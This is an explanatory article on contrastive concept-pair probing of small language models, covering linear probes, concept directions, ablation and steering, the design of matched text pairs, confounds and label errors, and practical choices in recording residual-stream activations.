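# Contrastive concept-pair probing of residual-stream activations in small language models

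## Background: activations, concept directions and probes

Contrastive concept-pair probing is a method for finding where and how a language model encodes a concept such as happiness. A researcher writes pairs of texts that match as closely as possible except in the concept, runs each text through the model, and records the vectors the model computes. The researcher then looks for the direction along which the vectors for the two sides of the pairs differ, called the concept direction. A probe is a simple classifier that scores texts from the recorded vectors. Most of this work uses small language models, with roughly 100 million to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

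A direction that separates happy texts from sad ones is usually easy to find, but it is harder to determine what that direction represents and whether the model uses it.

### One pair inside a small transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks that take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every possible next token. If each word is one token, the sentences "I got the job and called my mother" and "I lost the job and called my mother" have eight tokens each. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. A small model might use embeddings of 1,024 numbers and have 24 layers.

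Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network of the ordinary kind) works on each token position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector at a position. Both add to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l) is the vector at one token position as it enters layer l. It equals the token's embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the value of the stream for one text, at one token and one layer. A model with 24 layers plus the embeddings yields 8 × 25 = 200 activations for each eight-token sentence.

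The activations at "I" are the same in both sentences at every layer, because a position receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, and the sentences have not yet differed. At "got" and "lost" the activations differ from the embedding onward. "Mother" has the same embedding in both sentences, so any difference there in a later layer must have come through attention, starting from "got" or "lost". That difference may reflect only which verb the sentence contained, rather than anything about happiness.

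In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models, processes sentiment in short film reviews. They found attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) that copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the neutral word "movie". Other heads then move it from "movie" to the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

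Researchers look for directions in the residual stream because of two of its properties. First, information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so something added at layer 8 may still be present at layer 15. Second, the individual numbers in the vector have no special role. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the weights that connect the layers to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single number, such as number 417 of the 1,024, to represent happiness. It is more natural to look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the numbers.

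### Reading a concept with a linear probe

A linear probe gives every activation h a score:

s = w·h + b

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of the products, and b shifts the threshold. If the probe's job is to tell happy from sad, a score above zero means "happy". The usual version is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and picks w and b so that the labelled texts get high probabilities for their correct labels. Dividing w by its own length gives a unit vector, and that is one way to obtain a concept direction. (A simpler one subtracts the mean activation of the sad texts from the mean of the happy ones.)

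A perfect score on the training texts is almost no evidence that a linear classifier will work on other texts. With 1,024 numbers per activation, it can generally separate up to 1,025 texts however they are labelled, even at random. Researchers therefore report held-out accuracy, the share of texts outside the training set that the classifier labels correctly.

The other common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive text above a random negative one, so 0.5 matches random guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, if three held-out happy texts score 2.1, 1.3 and 0.4, and three sad ones score 0.9, −0.5 and −1.2, the happy text scores higher in eight of the nine happy–sad pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Accuracy is 5/6, because one sad text scores above zero. Raising b by 2 puts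 every text above zero, which lowers accuracy to 1/2 but leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. AUROC is therefore the better measure of whether the direction separates the texts, because accuracy also depends on the threshold.

A layer sweep repeats the measurement at every layer. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, ran one on Llama3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. They gave the model questions with a passage that either agreed or conflicted with the answer it had memorised. At each layer, they trained a logistic probe that used the last token's activation to distinguish the two cases. Accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90% near layer 14 and then fell slightly.

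### The linear representation hypothesis

A linear probe works only if the concept lies, at least roughly, along a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that language models generally encode high-level concepts this way, so that "happier" means "further along this vector". Its exact content varies from paper to paper. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes concepts as directions, while Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, describe them as linear subspaces, which may have several dimensions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates a stricter definition from Park and colleagues for attributes that are either present or absent. One of its conditions is that adding the attribute's vector to the model's representation of a text must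 raise the probability that the attribute is present in the output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they count as the same.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation (the model adds a fixed vector when a feature is present) from linear accessibility (some probe can recover the feature), using "cat" and "happy" as its example. The distinction matters for probing because the best direction for detecting a feature can differ from the direction in which the model writes it, even when everything is linear. Suppose the model adds (1, 0) for a text about a cat and (0.6, 0.8) for a happy text. These vectors overlap, so if a researcher scores texts with the happy vector itself, a cat text with no happiness in it still gets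 0.6. The probe (0, 1.25) instead gives the cat vector 0 and the happy vector 1. The cosine of the angle between this probe and the happy vector is 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions.

*Beyond the Black Box* cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found linear representations of place and time, and by Marks and Tegmark, who found a direction that separates true from false statements across topics. Tigges and colleagues report that one direction captures most of sentiment across several tasks. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, points to concepts that a single direction does not capture. Engels and colleagues found circular representations of time-related concepts, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal (a model's declining to answer) occupies a cone of many directions.

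A linear probe can detect a concept accurately even if the model does not represent that concept as a single direction. For example, if a model placed the twelve months on a circle, a straight line would still separate the summer months from the winter ones without error, and the probe's accuracy alone would not reveal the circle.

### Three questions, and three ways to intervene

Whether a concept can be read from the activations, how the model encodes it, and whether the model uses it are separate questions.

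A held-out AUROC well above 0.5 shows that a probe can read the concept from the activations, at least for texts like the ones tested. To learn what form the concept takes there, a researcher also has to test whether one direction is enough, whether happiness and sadness are two ends of one axis or two separate things, and whether the direction is the same at layer 8 and layer 15. No probe, however accurate, can show that the model uses the concept, because the researcher trains the probe outside the model, and the model's later layers may never use the direction it finds. Wang and colleagues make the same point about decodability, their word for how well a probe can read a concept.

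To test whether a model uses a concept direction, researchers change the activation h partway through a run and see how the output changes. In the formulas below, u is a concept direction of length 1, and h·u is the component of h along it. The last column gives an example in which h·u is 3 for the happy sentence and −2 for its sad partner.

| Intervention | Formula | What it does | Effect on the happy sentence |
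|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | h' = h − (h·u)u | Removes the component along u and leaves the rest of h alone | 3 becomes 0 |
| Activation patching along a direction | h' = h + (g·u − h·u)u | Replaces the component with the one from another text's activation, g | 3 becomes −2 |
| Steering | h' = h + a·u | Adds a chosen amount a of the direction while the model writes | with a = −4, 3 becomes −1 |

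Ablation, steering and patching provide different kinds of evidence. Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction, while steering tests only whether the direction can change the output. That is a weaker claim, because steering hard enough may produce activations that no real text would produce. Tigges and colleagues were wary of their own steering results for this reason, and trusted them partly because they agreed with the results of patching, which takes its replacement value from a real text.

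### Where the method came from

Layer-by-layer probing began with image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of image-classification networks. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Each layer computes only from the previous layer's output, so it cannot add information about the picture. Alain and Bengio explained that the error falls because later layers arrange the information in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily, much as a person can recognize a lion in a photograph but not in the file's raw bytes. They also found that in a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A rise in probe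 accuracy from one layer to the next is therefore not in itself evidence that the model has learned the concept.

Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the classes that the networks were trained on. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the user choose the concept. To define "striped", the user collects pictures of striped things (in some experiments 30 were enough) and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is called the concept activation vector. Kim and colleagues then calculated how much a tiny step along that vector would change the network's score for, say, "zebra", and reported the share of zebra pictures for which the change was positive. Because even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, they repeated the training, typically 500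 times with different random pictures, and kept only the concepts whose results were consistent across runs. They also trained vectors on one concept against another, such as brown hair against black hair. Researchers who study happiness in text must likewise choose whether to contrast happy texts with sad or neutral ones.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, brought in matched pairs of texts and did away with the labels. For each yes–no question they wrote one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". They subtracted the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", so that the answer word itself would drop out. Their method, contrast-consistent search, then trains a probe whose two probabilities for a pair, p⁺ and p⁻, make this loss small:

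[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the other keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Training without labels does not determine which end of the probe's direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

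Activation addition changes what a model writes by using the difference between its activations on two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through a model and subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continued other text. The method required no training, and they demonstrated it on models including GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

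Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, combined reading and steering in one research programme and named it. They put each text into a template that mentions the concept, recorded the activation at the last token, and took the main axis of variation among the differences between texts. Typically, 5 to 128 texts were enough. Their most useful contribution for a sceptical reader is a ranking of evidence. High accuracy in reading a concept shows only correlation. Showing that the activity has a causal effect requires manipulating it, showing that it is necessary requires removing it, and showing that it is sufficient requires removing and then restoring it. They say that most of their own experiments tested correlation and manipulation.

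A single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", gives a noisy vector because the prompts differ in more than sentiment. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al.) averaged the activation difference over hundreds of pairs. Each pair used the same multiple-choice question followed by two different answer letters, so the two texts differed by a single token. The models were Meta's Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Averaging over many tightly matched pairs has since become standard.

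### Why small models

These methods require access to a model's activations. A company that offers its model only through a website or a programming interface returns text but not activations. Henry describes a study in which Sofroniew and colleagues found representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model. Its developer, Anthropic, has not released the weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. They can make such measurements on GPT-2, Pythia or Llama, which anyone can download.

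Small models can also be studied on a single graphics card. At two bytes per parameter, a model with one billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes and one with ten billion takes up 20, which fits on a card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The 200 activations of the sentence about the job take up about 0.4 megabytes, so storing every layer and every token for a thousand such sentences takes less than half a gigabyte. Panickssery and colleagues needed under five minutes on one card to make a vector.

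Small models also come in families. The non-profit laboratory EleutherAI released Pythia in many sizes, along with copies saved during training, so researchers can compare results across both. Tigges and colleagues studied GPT-2 and Pythia models from 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues followed twelve concepts through 19 stages of training in two Pythia models. Henry, an independent researcher, compared 35 models from eight families. The second version of that paper, from August 2026, corrects and retracts claims in the first.

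Results from small models may not hold in larger ones, as *Representation Engineering* illustrates. Zou and colleagues tested their truthfulness directions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Depending on the texts used to find the direction, accuracy was 55 to 59% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 50 to 54% in the 13-billion one and 66 to 70% in the 70-billion one. Extrapolating from the two smaller models would have wrongly predicted even lower accuracy in the largest.

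## Writing the contrastive texts

The texts define the concept, because subtracting the mean activation of sad texts from that of happy ones gives a vector that reflects every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that separate secure program code from insecure code. They define a contrastive dataset as one in which each text has a counterpart that differs from it only in the chosen concept, and they warn that the texts may also trigger unwanted concepts. Ordinary language can't fully meet this definition, because some word has to convey the happiness, and that word has other properties too.

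### What the mean difference contains

Suppose that each property of a text adds its own vector to the activation, as the linear representation hypothesis holds. The difference in means is then

d = Δc·v(c) + Δ1·v(1) + Δ2·v(2) + … + noise

Here v(c) is the vector for happiness, and Δc is how much more happiness the happy texts contain on average. The other vectors belong to confounds, which are other properties that differ between the two sides, usually length, topic, emotion words and punctuation. If 60% of the happy texts and 10% of the sad ones end in an exclamation mark, the Δ for exclamation marks is 0.5. A confound drops out of d only when its Δ is zero.

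The sentences "I got the job and called my mother" and "I lost the job and called my mother" have the same length, topic and punctuation, and neither contains an emotion word. But success is still a confound, because the sentences state a success and a failure and the reader infers the mood. If the first coordinate represents happiness and the second represents success, a happy success lies at (1, 1) and a sad failure at (−1, −1). If every pair follows this pattern, the difference in means is (2, 2), which points halfway between happiness and success.

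To balance the set, the researcher adds sentences about happy failures and sad successes. The happy sentences now average (1, 0) and the sad ones (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0), which has no success component. The table gives each sentence's component along the two resulting directions, both scaled to length 1.

| Sentence | Happiness, success | Direction from unbalanced pairs | Direction from balanced set |
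|---|---|---|---|
| I got the job and danced all the way home | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| I lost the job and danced all the way home | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| I got the job and wept all the way home | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| I lost the job and wept all the way home | (−1, −1) | −1.41 | −1 |

The unbalanced direction does not separate happy failures from sad successes. Partial balancing only partly fixes this. If three quarters of the happy texts and one quarter of the sad ones report a success, the difference is (2, 1).

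Balancing fully cancels the effect of success only if success adds the same vector to happy and sad texts, which may not be true in a nonlinear network. The balanced set also has a new confound, because every happy sentence mentions dancing and every sad one mentions weeping. Researchers can address this by varying the details across pairs. Suppose the quirks of each pair contribute a vector of length r, and these vectors point in unrelated directions. Their average over n pairs has a length of about r/√n, which is 16% of r for 40 pairs and 6% for 250. But averaging does not shrink a difference that recurs in every pair.

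Such recurring differences are common even in widely used test sets. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, describe an audit of the two-choice form of TruthfulQA, where each question comes with a true and a false answer. They removed the pairs whose surface form revealed the answer, which left 476 of 790. In two other benchmarks, HaluEval QA and MedHallu, surface form revealed even more about the answers. They also released 131 pairs with the opposite surface cues to those in TruthfulQA, so a probe that depends on the cues should do worse than chance on them.

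### Templates, passages and situations

A fixed template offers the most control. Tigges and colleagues built film reviews from the frame "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", followed by the start of a conclusion for the model to complete. In each review, the adjective and verb are either both positive (such as "incredible" and "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible" and "hated"), drawn from a pool of 85 adjectives and 8 verbs. Topic, punctuation and word order are the same in every review, so they cannot contribute to the difference between the positive and negative activations. The sentiment words also have fixed places in the template, so Tigges and colleagues could compute their directions at the adjectives alone and keep all the verbs and 30 of the adjectives for testing.

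The drawback is that every text is a verdict on a film. A person can love a film that made them cry all evening, so approval is not the same as happiness. Tigges and colleagues claim only to have found a sentiment direction, which may not be a happiness direction.

Another of their templates describes two characters, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both get an invitation to a grand gala, and the model continues a sentence about how one of them feels. If a researcher changes only the name in that last sentence, both versions still contain "loves" and "hates", so counting emotion words cannot separate them, and the model has to connect the name to the right preference.

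Matched pairs are harder to get from text that people wrote for other purposes. Tigges and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews with human sentiment labels for every phrase. They first removed the 17% of phrases that the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model misclassified. They then matched phrases with equal numbers of tokens, to make it likelier that the sentiment words stood at similar positions, and obtained 460 pairs. Removing the misclassified phrases makes sense for studying how the model reaches a correct answer, but it also leaves out the texts on which a sentiment direction would work least well.

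Longer passages are more varied but less controlled. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) uses the Rosetta Concept Pairs dataset, which has 250 pairs for each of 17 concepts, including sentiment, sarcasm, urgency and deception. Each passage is a paragraph of roughly 150 to 350 tokens, and the two passages in a pair share a topic and a register (level of formality). Fourteen large language models from five companies wrote the passages, with about twelve contributing to a typical topic. A pair entered the dataset only if all the models that contributed to it agreed on which passage expressed the concept.

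A paragraph can express urgency through a deadline, a short sentence or a slammed door, so no single word has to recur across the pairs. But 300 tokens also leave room for the paragraphs in a pair to differ in ways other than the concept. A model that writes a sad paragraph about a garden may also use slower sentences, an evening setting and fewer people. Sharing a topic doesn't prevent these differences, and a person comparing two paragraphs is less likely to notice them than a swapped adjective in a template.

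Another option is to describe situations without emotion words, so that the resulting direction cannot simply be a detector for a word such as "afraid". An informal experiment on the smallest GPT-2 model used 40 such pairs to look for a fear direction. One pair contrasted a person at the edge of a rooftop with a person at the edge of a meadow. Another contrasted someone alone in a parking garage at midnight with someone alone in a living room at sunset.

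The direction may still detect something other than fear. The frightening situations also involve danger, unfamiliar places and, in the second example, a later hour. The experimenter acknowledged that the direction might represent threat or general arousal. At every layer it separated ten held-out pairs with no overlap, but this could not rule out those alternatives because the held-out pairs were written the same way as the others. A more informative set would include frightening situations without physical danger, such as waiting for a medical result, and dangerous ones without fear, such as a trained climber's routine descent.

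### Opposites and absences

Every design also requires choosing what to contrast the concept with. For happiness, an opposite-pole pair contrasts happy text with sad text, while a concept-absent pair contrasts happy text with text that lacks the concept. For example, a concept-absent pair might match "I got the job and called my mother" with "I looked up the job and called my mother".

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, chose concept-absent texts because they were testing whether a model still represents a concept after being told not to mention it, which required a baseline without the concept. Their library has 136 prompt templates covering 17 concept categories, and their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept they wrote positive examples and matched negatives, which keep the context but omit the concept.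 They also wrote hard negatives, which come close to the concept without expressing it. For a white bear, a hard negative could be an arctic landscape with no animals. For happiness, it could be a birthday party described only by its guest list. Without such texts, a probe for happiness might score well just by detecting parties.

Opposite-pole pairs raise a different problem, and Tigges and colleagues describe it as a limitation of their own work. They asked whether a model has one sentiment axis with two ends, or separate directions for positive and negative. They concluded that the question is not well defined, because they had also found a direction for words with any emotional charge, whichever way it points. Call that direction x (the word has a valence) and the sentiment direction y (which valence it has). Then

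positive: p = x + y

negative: n = x − y

One can also start from p and n and recover x = (p + n)/2 and y = (p − n)/2. Both pairs span the same plane, and neither description is more correct.

Subtracting sad texts from happy ones gives p − n = 2y. The emotional charge x cancels, so the resulting direction contains no information about whether a text is emotional. In the table, x and y are perpendicular and have length 1. A happy text lies at x + y, a sad text at x − y and a neutral text at zero. The last three columns give each text's component along the resulting direction, which is also scaled to length 1.

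| Contrast | Difference in means | Happy text | Neutral text | Sad text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy minus sad | 2y | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Happy minus neutral | x + y | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Happy and sad together minus neutral | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Happy minus an equal mix of sad and neutral | 0.5x + 1.5y | 1.26 | 0 | −0.63 |

A neutral text scores 0 on the happy-minus-sad direction, and so does a bittersweet text that has emotional charge but leans neither way. This makes happy-minus-sad the wrong contrast for testing whether the model registers emotion.

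Happy minus neutral has the opposite weakness, because it mixes charge with sign. In the table the two happen to cancel for sad texts. If the charge were three times as strong as the sign, happy texts would lie at 3x + y and sad ones at 3x − y. The direction from the happy–neutral pairs would then give happy texts 3.2 and sad texts 2.5, so a probe built on it would respond to sad texts almost as strongly as to happy ones. Putting both sad and neutral texts on the negative side reduces this risk, as the last row shows, though how much depends on the strength of the charge.

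Another way to remove x is to contrast one emotion with many. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories that were each about one emotion. As Henry summarises the method, they averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all the emotions. This removes whatever all the stories share, including their emotional charge and the fact that they are stories. The result depends on which emotions are included. If most are unpleasant, the mean is unpleasant too, and even a mildly sad emotion can come out on the pleasant side.

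### Faults that a high score does not reveal

Henry designed the Rosetta pairs as concept-absent pairs and then had people check them. Thirty-one raters gave 540 usable ratings of 180 pairs. For 14 of the 17 concepts, at least 76% of the ratings confirmed that the pair showed the intended contrast. The figure was about 63% each for causation and deception, and 45% for moral valence. None of the ten moral-valence pairs met the stricter standard of at least two raters finding the pair clean.

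For these three concepts, many of the passages meant to lack the concept expressed its opposite. For moral valence, the negative passages were morally bad when they should have been morally neutral. The resulting direction therefore runs from bad to good, and the part of the activation that represents moral content of either kind has largely cancelled, as x did above. Henry argues that the direction is still a valid measurement of the contrast in the pairs, and that only its name is wrong. Leaving out the three concepts did not change the paper's main percentage.

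The check covered only 180 of the 4,249 pairs (about 4%), with about 30 ratings per concept. At that size, the gap between 76% and 63% is about four ratings, so the check does not sharply separate sound concepts from doubtful ones. Across all concepts, 119 of the 180 pairs (about two-thirds) were clean on this first pass. Even with so few ratings, the moral-valence result is too low to attribute to chance, and no automatic measure had flagged it.

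Henry explains that a probe perfectly separates passages with opposite meanings. An AUROC of 1 does not show whether the sides differ in moral content, moral polarity or punctuation. Testing on held-out pairs does not reveal a confound that those pairs share. A confound can even improve the score. In the job example, the means are 2.83 apart in the unbalanced set and only 2 apart in the balanced set, so a researcher who kept the set with the greater separation would keep the worse one.

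Labels can be wrong as well. One of the 17 concepts is exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. In the original dataset, about 72% of its pairs had the positive and negative labels swapped. Each swapped pair contributes −d to the average where a correct one contributes d, so the result is

0.28d − 0.72d = −0.44d

Scaling the vector to length 1 hides that it was too short, leaving a direction that looks ordinary but points the wrong way. If all the labels had been swapped, every measure of separation would have been exactly as good as with correct labels. Swapping 72% of them lowers the separation scores, but a concept that the model encodes weakly would also score low. Henry corrected the labels, which left 249 pairs, and repeated the measurements.

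Unexpectedly low scores can at least prompt a closer look. Henry marked deception for a further audit partly because even logistic regression, which separated the other concepts almost perfectly, did slightly worse on it in all six models of one comparison. Reading some of the pairs is a much easier way to check for swapped labels. With 72% of the labels wrong, three pairs drawn at random would have had a 98% chance of including at least one wrong label.

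### When models write all the texts

Reading the pairs is less effective at catching a bias that runs through the whole dataset, which is likely when one model writes every text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all seven concept datasets used in *The Concept Allocation Zone*. Henry calls this the work's most significant limitation, because the measurements may reflect Claude's idea of each concept projected onto other models. On four models, Henry compared these pairs with a pool of pairs from the 14 generators. Categories of concepts appeared through the layers in the same broad order, but the layer of greatest separation for individual concepts moved by a median of about 9.4 percentage points of the model's depth, or roughly two layers in a 24-layer model. A claim that happiness peaks at layer 14 rather than layer 12 could therefore depend entirely on which model wrote the texts.

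Using 14 generators reduces the influence of each. Henry reports that leaving out any one of them did not change the results. That test can detect a habit peculiar to one generator, but not one that all 14 share. They could easily share habits, since all are transformer language models trained on large and probably overlapping collections of text. If all of them tend to set sad passages in the rain, removing any one generator leaves that pattern in the data. The unanimity rule may make this worse, because the passages on which every model agrees are likely to be the most conventional. The human raters do not solve the problem, because they can confirm that a passage is sad without noticing that most of the sad passages are set in the rain.

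Tigges and colleagues could test the directions from their templates on human-written reviews. Henry specifies an equivalent test for the Rosetta concepts but has not yet run it. The test would recompute the directions from human-written pairs, alongside a control set matched for register. If the new directions differed from the original ones, the original pairs would partly measure how language models write about a concept.

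## Recording the activations: which token, which text and which settings

With the pairs written, the researcher has to turn each text into vectors. The usual procedure is short:

1. Split the text into tokens and run it through the model once.
2. At every layer, copy the residual stream at a fixed point in the layer.
3. Keep the vector at one token, or average the vectors over several tokens.
4. Store the result with the text's label, so that each text has one vector per layer.

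Step 3 saves a lot of storage. A 300-token paragraph in a 24-layer model with 1,024 numbers per activation yields 7,500 activations, or about 15 megabytes, so 250 pairs of such paragraphs take up 7.7 gigabytes. Keeping one vector per text and layer reduces this to 26 megabytes. But the choice of token affects what the vectors contain, and so do several settings that papers often don't report.

### The point in the layer, and its number

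Most researchers copy the residual stream after both the attention and the MLP have added to it, using a hook, a small function that runs at a chosen point in the model's computation.

The two common libraries number this point differently. TransformerLens, which is made for studying the insides of language models, calls layers blocks, counts them from 0, and names a block's finished output `hook_resid_post`. Hugging Face's transformers library, which is used to run open models, returns a list named `hidden_states` that starts with the embedding, so the output of block N is `hidden_states[N+1]`. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, checked this on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by recording vectors for 21 emotions with both libraries. Block 11 in TransformerLens matched `hidden_states[12]` with a mean cosine of 0.999998. The check covered one layer of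 one model, but there is little reason to expect a different result elsewhere, because both libraries read the same quantity.

For many models, including GPT-2 and Llama, Hugging Face rescales the final entry in its list of hidden states before returning it, so that entry, unlike the others, does not match the raw residual stream.

Papers also number layers differently. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, uses "layer 0" for the output of the first layer. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, use it for the embedding.

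| Point in the model | TransformerLens | Hugging Face | Hollowell | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | block 0, hook_resid_pre | hidden_states[0] | no number | layer 0 |
| Output of the first layer | block 0, hook_resid_post | hidden_states[1] | layer 0 | layer 1 |
| Output of the twelfth layer | block 11, hook_resid_post | hidden_states[12] | layer 11 | layer 12 |

In a 24-layer model, an indexing error of one layer is about 4% of the depth. That hardly affects a broad claim about the middle of the network, but it matters if a researcher computes a direction with one library and adds it back with another that numbers layers differently.

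TransformerLens can also change a model's weights while loading them. One option shifts each vector the layers output so that its numbers average zero, which changes the recorded vectors but not the model's predictions. Hollowell turned these options off so that the recordings would correspond to the weights Google released.

### Why the token matters

In the two sentences about the job, the activations at "I" are identical, and those at "got" and "lost" may differ in little more than the verb. Later positions can hold information about the whole event.

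Tigges and colleagues found attention heads that copy sentiment to the word "movie", and also found that models collect sentiment information at punctuation. They gave the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model film reviews with at least one comma and kept those it classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Ablating the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62%, which removed 38 of the 50 points above chance, or 76%. Ablating it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the points above chance. Ablating random directions at every token changed accuracy by less than 1%.

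The commas look less important when measured by logit difference, the gap between the raw scores the model gives two possible next tokens, here "positive" and "negative". Ablation everywhere shrank this gap by 71%, and ablation at the commas shrank it by 18%. The commas therefore account for a quarter of the reduction in the gap, compared with nearly half of the lost accuracy.

Tigges and colleagues also tested stories about two characters who love or hate parties. They replaced the attention heads' values at certain positions with those from a story with the opposite preferences, while holding fixed how much attention each position received. Replacing the values at the words before the commas reduced the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous" by 38%, and replacing those at the commas alone reduced it by 37%. When irrelevant sentences followed each preference, the punctuation mattered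 more as the added text got longer. Replacing the values at the periods had 0.29 times the effect of replacing those at the preference phrases when there was no extra text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 extra tokens.

Punctuation is a natural place to gather this information because no position can draw on later tokens. At "loves" in "John loves parties", the model has not yet processed what John loves. A comma after "parties" would be the first position after the complete phrase. For happy and sad pairs, the closing period is also the same token in both texts, so its embedding cannot contribute to the difference.

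Iyer and colleagues compared activations recorded at the final token with averages over multiple tokens in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 instruct model, which was further trained to follow instructions. They used 36,308 Reddit comments, each labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. They clustered the activations without using the labels, then used adjusted mutual information to measure how well the clusters matched the labels. This score is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. At the best layer for each method, it was 0.171 for the final token, 0.045 for the average over the comment's tokens and 0.042 for the average over the whole prompt. With only four broad sentiment classes, the scores were 0.129, 0.010 and 0.003, respectively.

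These recordings used a prompt that asked the model to identify the emotion in the comment. Without that request, agreement with the 28 labels was 0.106 instead of 0.171. The prompt also used the model's chat template, which adds fixed markers to separate the user's turn from the model's. Iyer and colleagues warn that the final position may therefore be one of these markers instead of the end of the written prompt. The final position comes just before the model's answer, so its activation probably reflects the answer the model is about to give. That makes it a good place to look for the model's judgement of a comment, but a poor place to test whether the model registers emotion without being asked.

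The clusters are also incomplete evidence about averaging. A linear probe can detect emotion even when emotion does not determine the main clusters, and Iyer and colleagues report probe results only for the final position.

### When averaging works

Other researchers have averaged activations over tokens and still found clear emotional structure. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) averaged over every token of nine short stories for each of 171 emotions in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main axis of variation among the emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. Hollowell, who averaged from the 50th token onward, found correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models.

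A rough calculation shows why averaging can suit stories better than Reddit comments. Suppose a text has T tokens and happiness adds an amount s to the activation at k of them. Each token also adds unrelated noise of typical size σ. Averaging reduces the happiness to s·k/T and the noise to σ/√T, so the ratio of happiness to noise is

(s/σ) · k/√T

At a single token that carries the happiness, the ratio is s/σ. Averaging is therefore better when k is greater than √T. For a 300-token story, the threshold is about 17 tokens, which a story about one emotion could easily pass. If the model gathers the happiness at only four or five punctuation marks, averaging over all 300 tokens makes it harder to detect. (The real threshold is higher, because noise at neighbouring tokens is not independent.)

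The study's aim matters as well. Iyer and colleagues needed a vector for each comment, while Hollowell averaged over 1,200 stories per emotion, which removes much of the noise in any single text.

Averaging can also make text length a confound. In many transformers, the activation at the first token has a much larger norm than the others and is almost the same for every text. Suppose its norm is 100 times that of an ordinary activation, and happy texts have 20 tokens while sad ones have 25. The average for a happy text then includes 1/20 of the first activation, and the average for a sad text includes 1/25. The difference, 1/100 of the first activation, is as large as an ordinary activation. Starting the average at a later token, as Hollowell did, avoids this problem.

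Software often processes several texts at once and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones to make them equally long. If the padding comes at the end, recording at the last position captures padding instead of the text's final token. Jeong specifies the last non-padding token, as do Iyer and colleagues.
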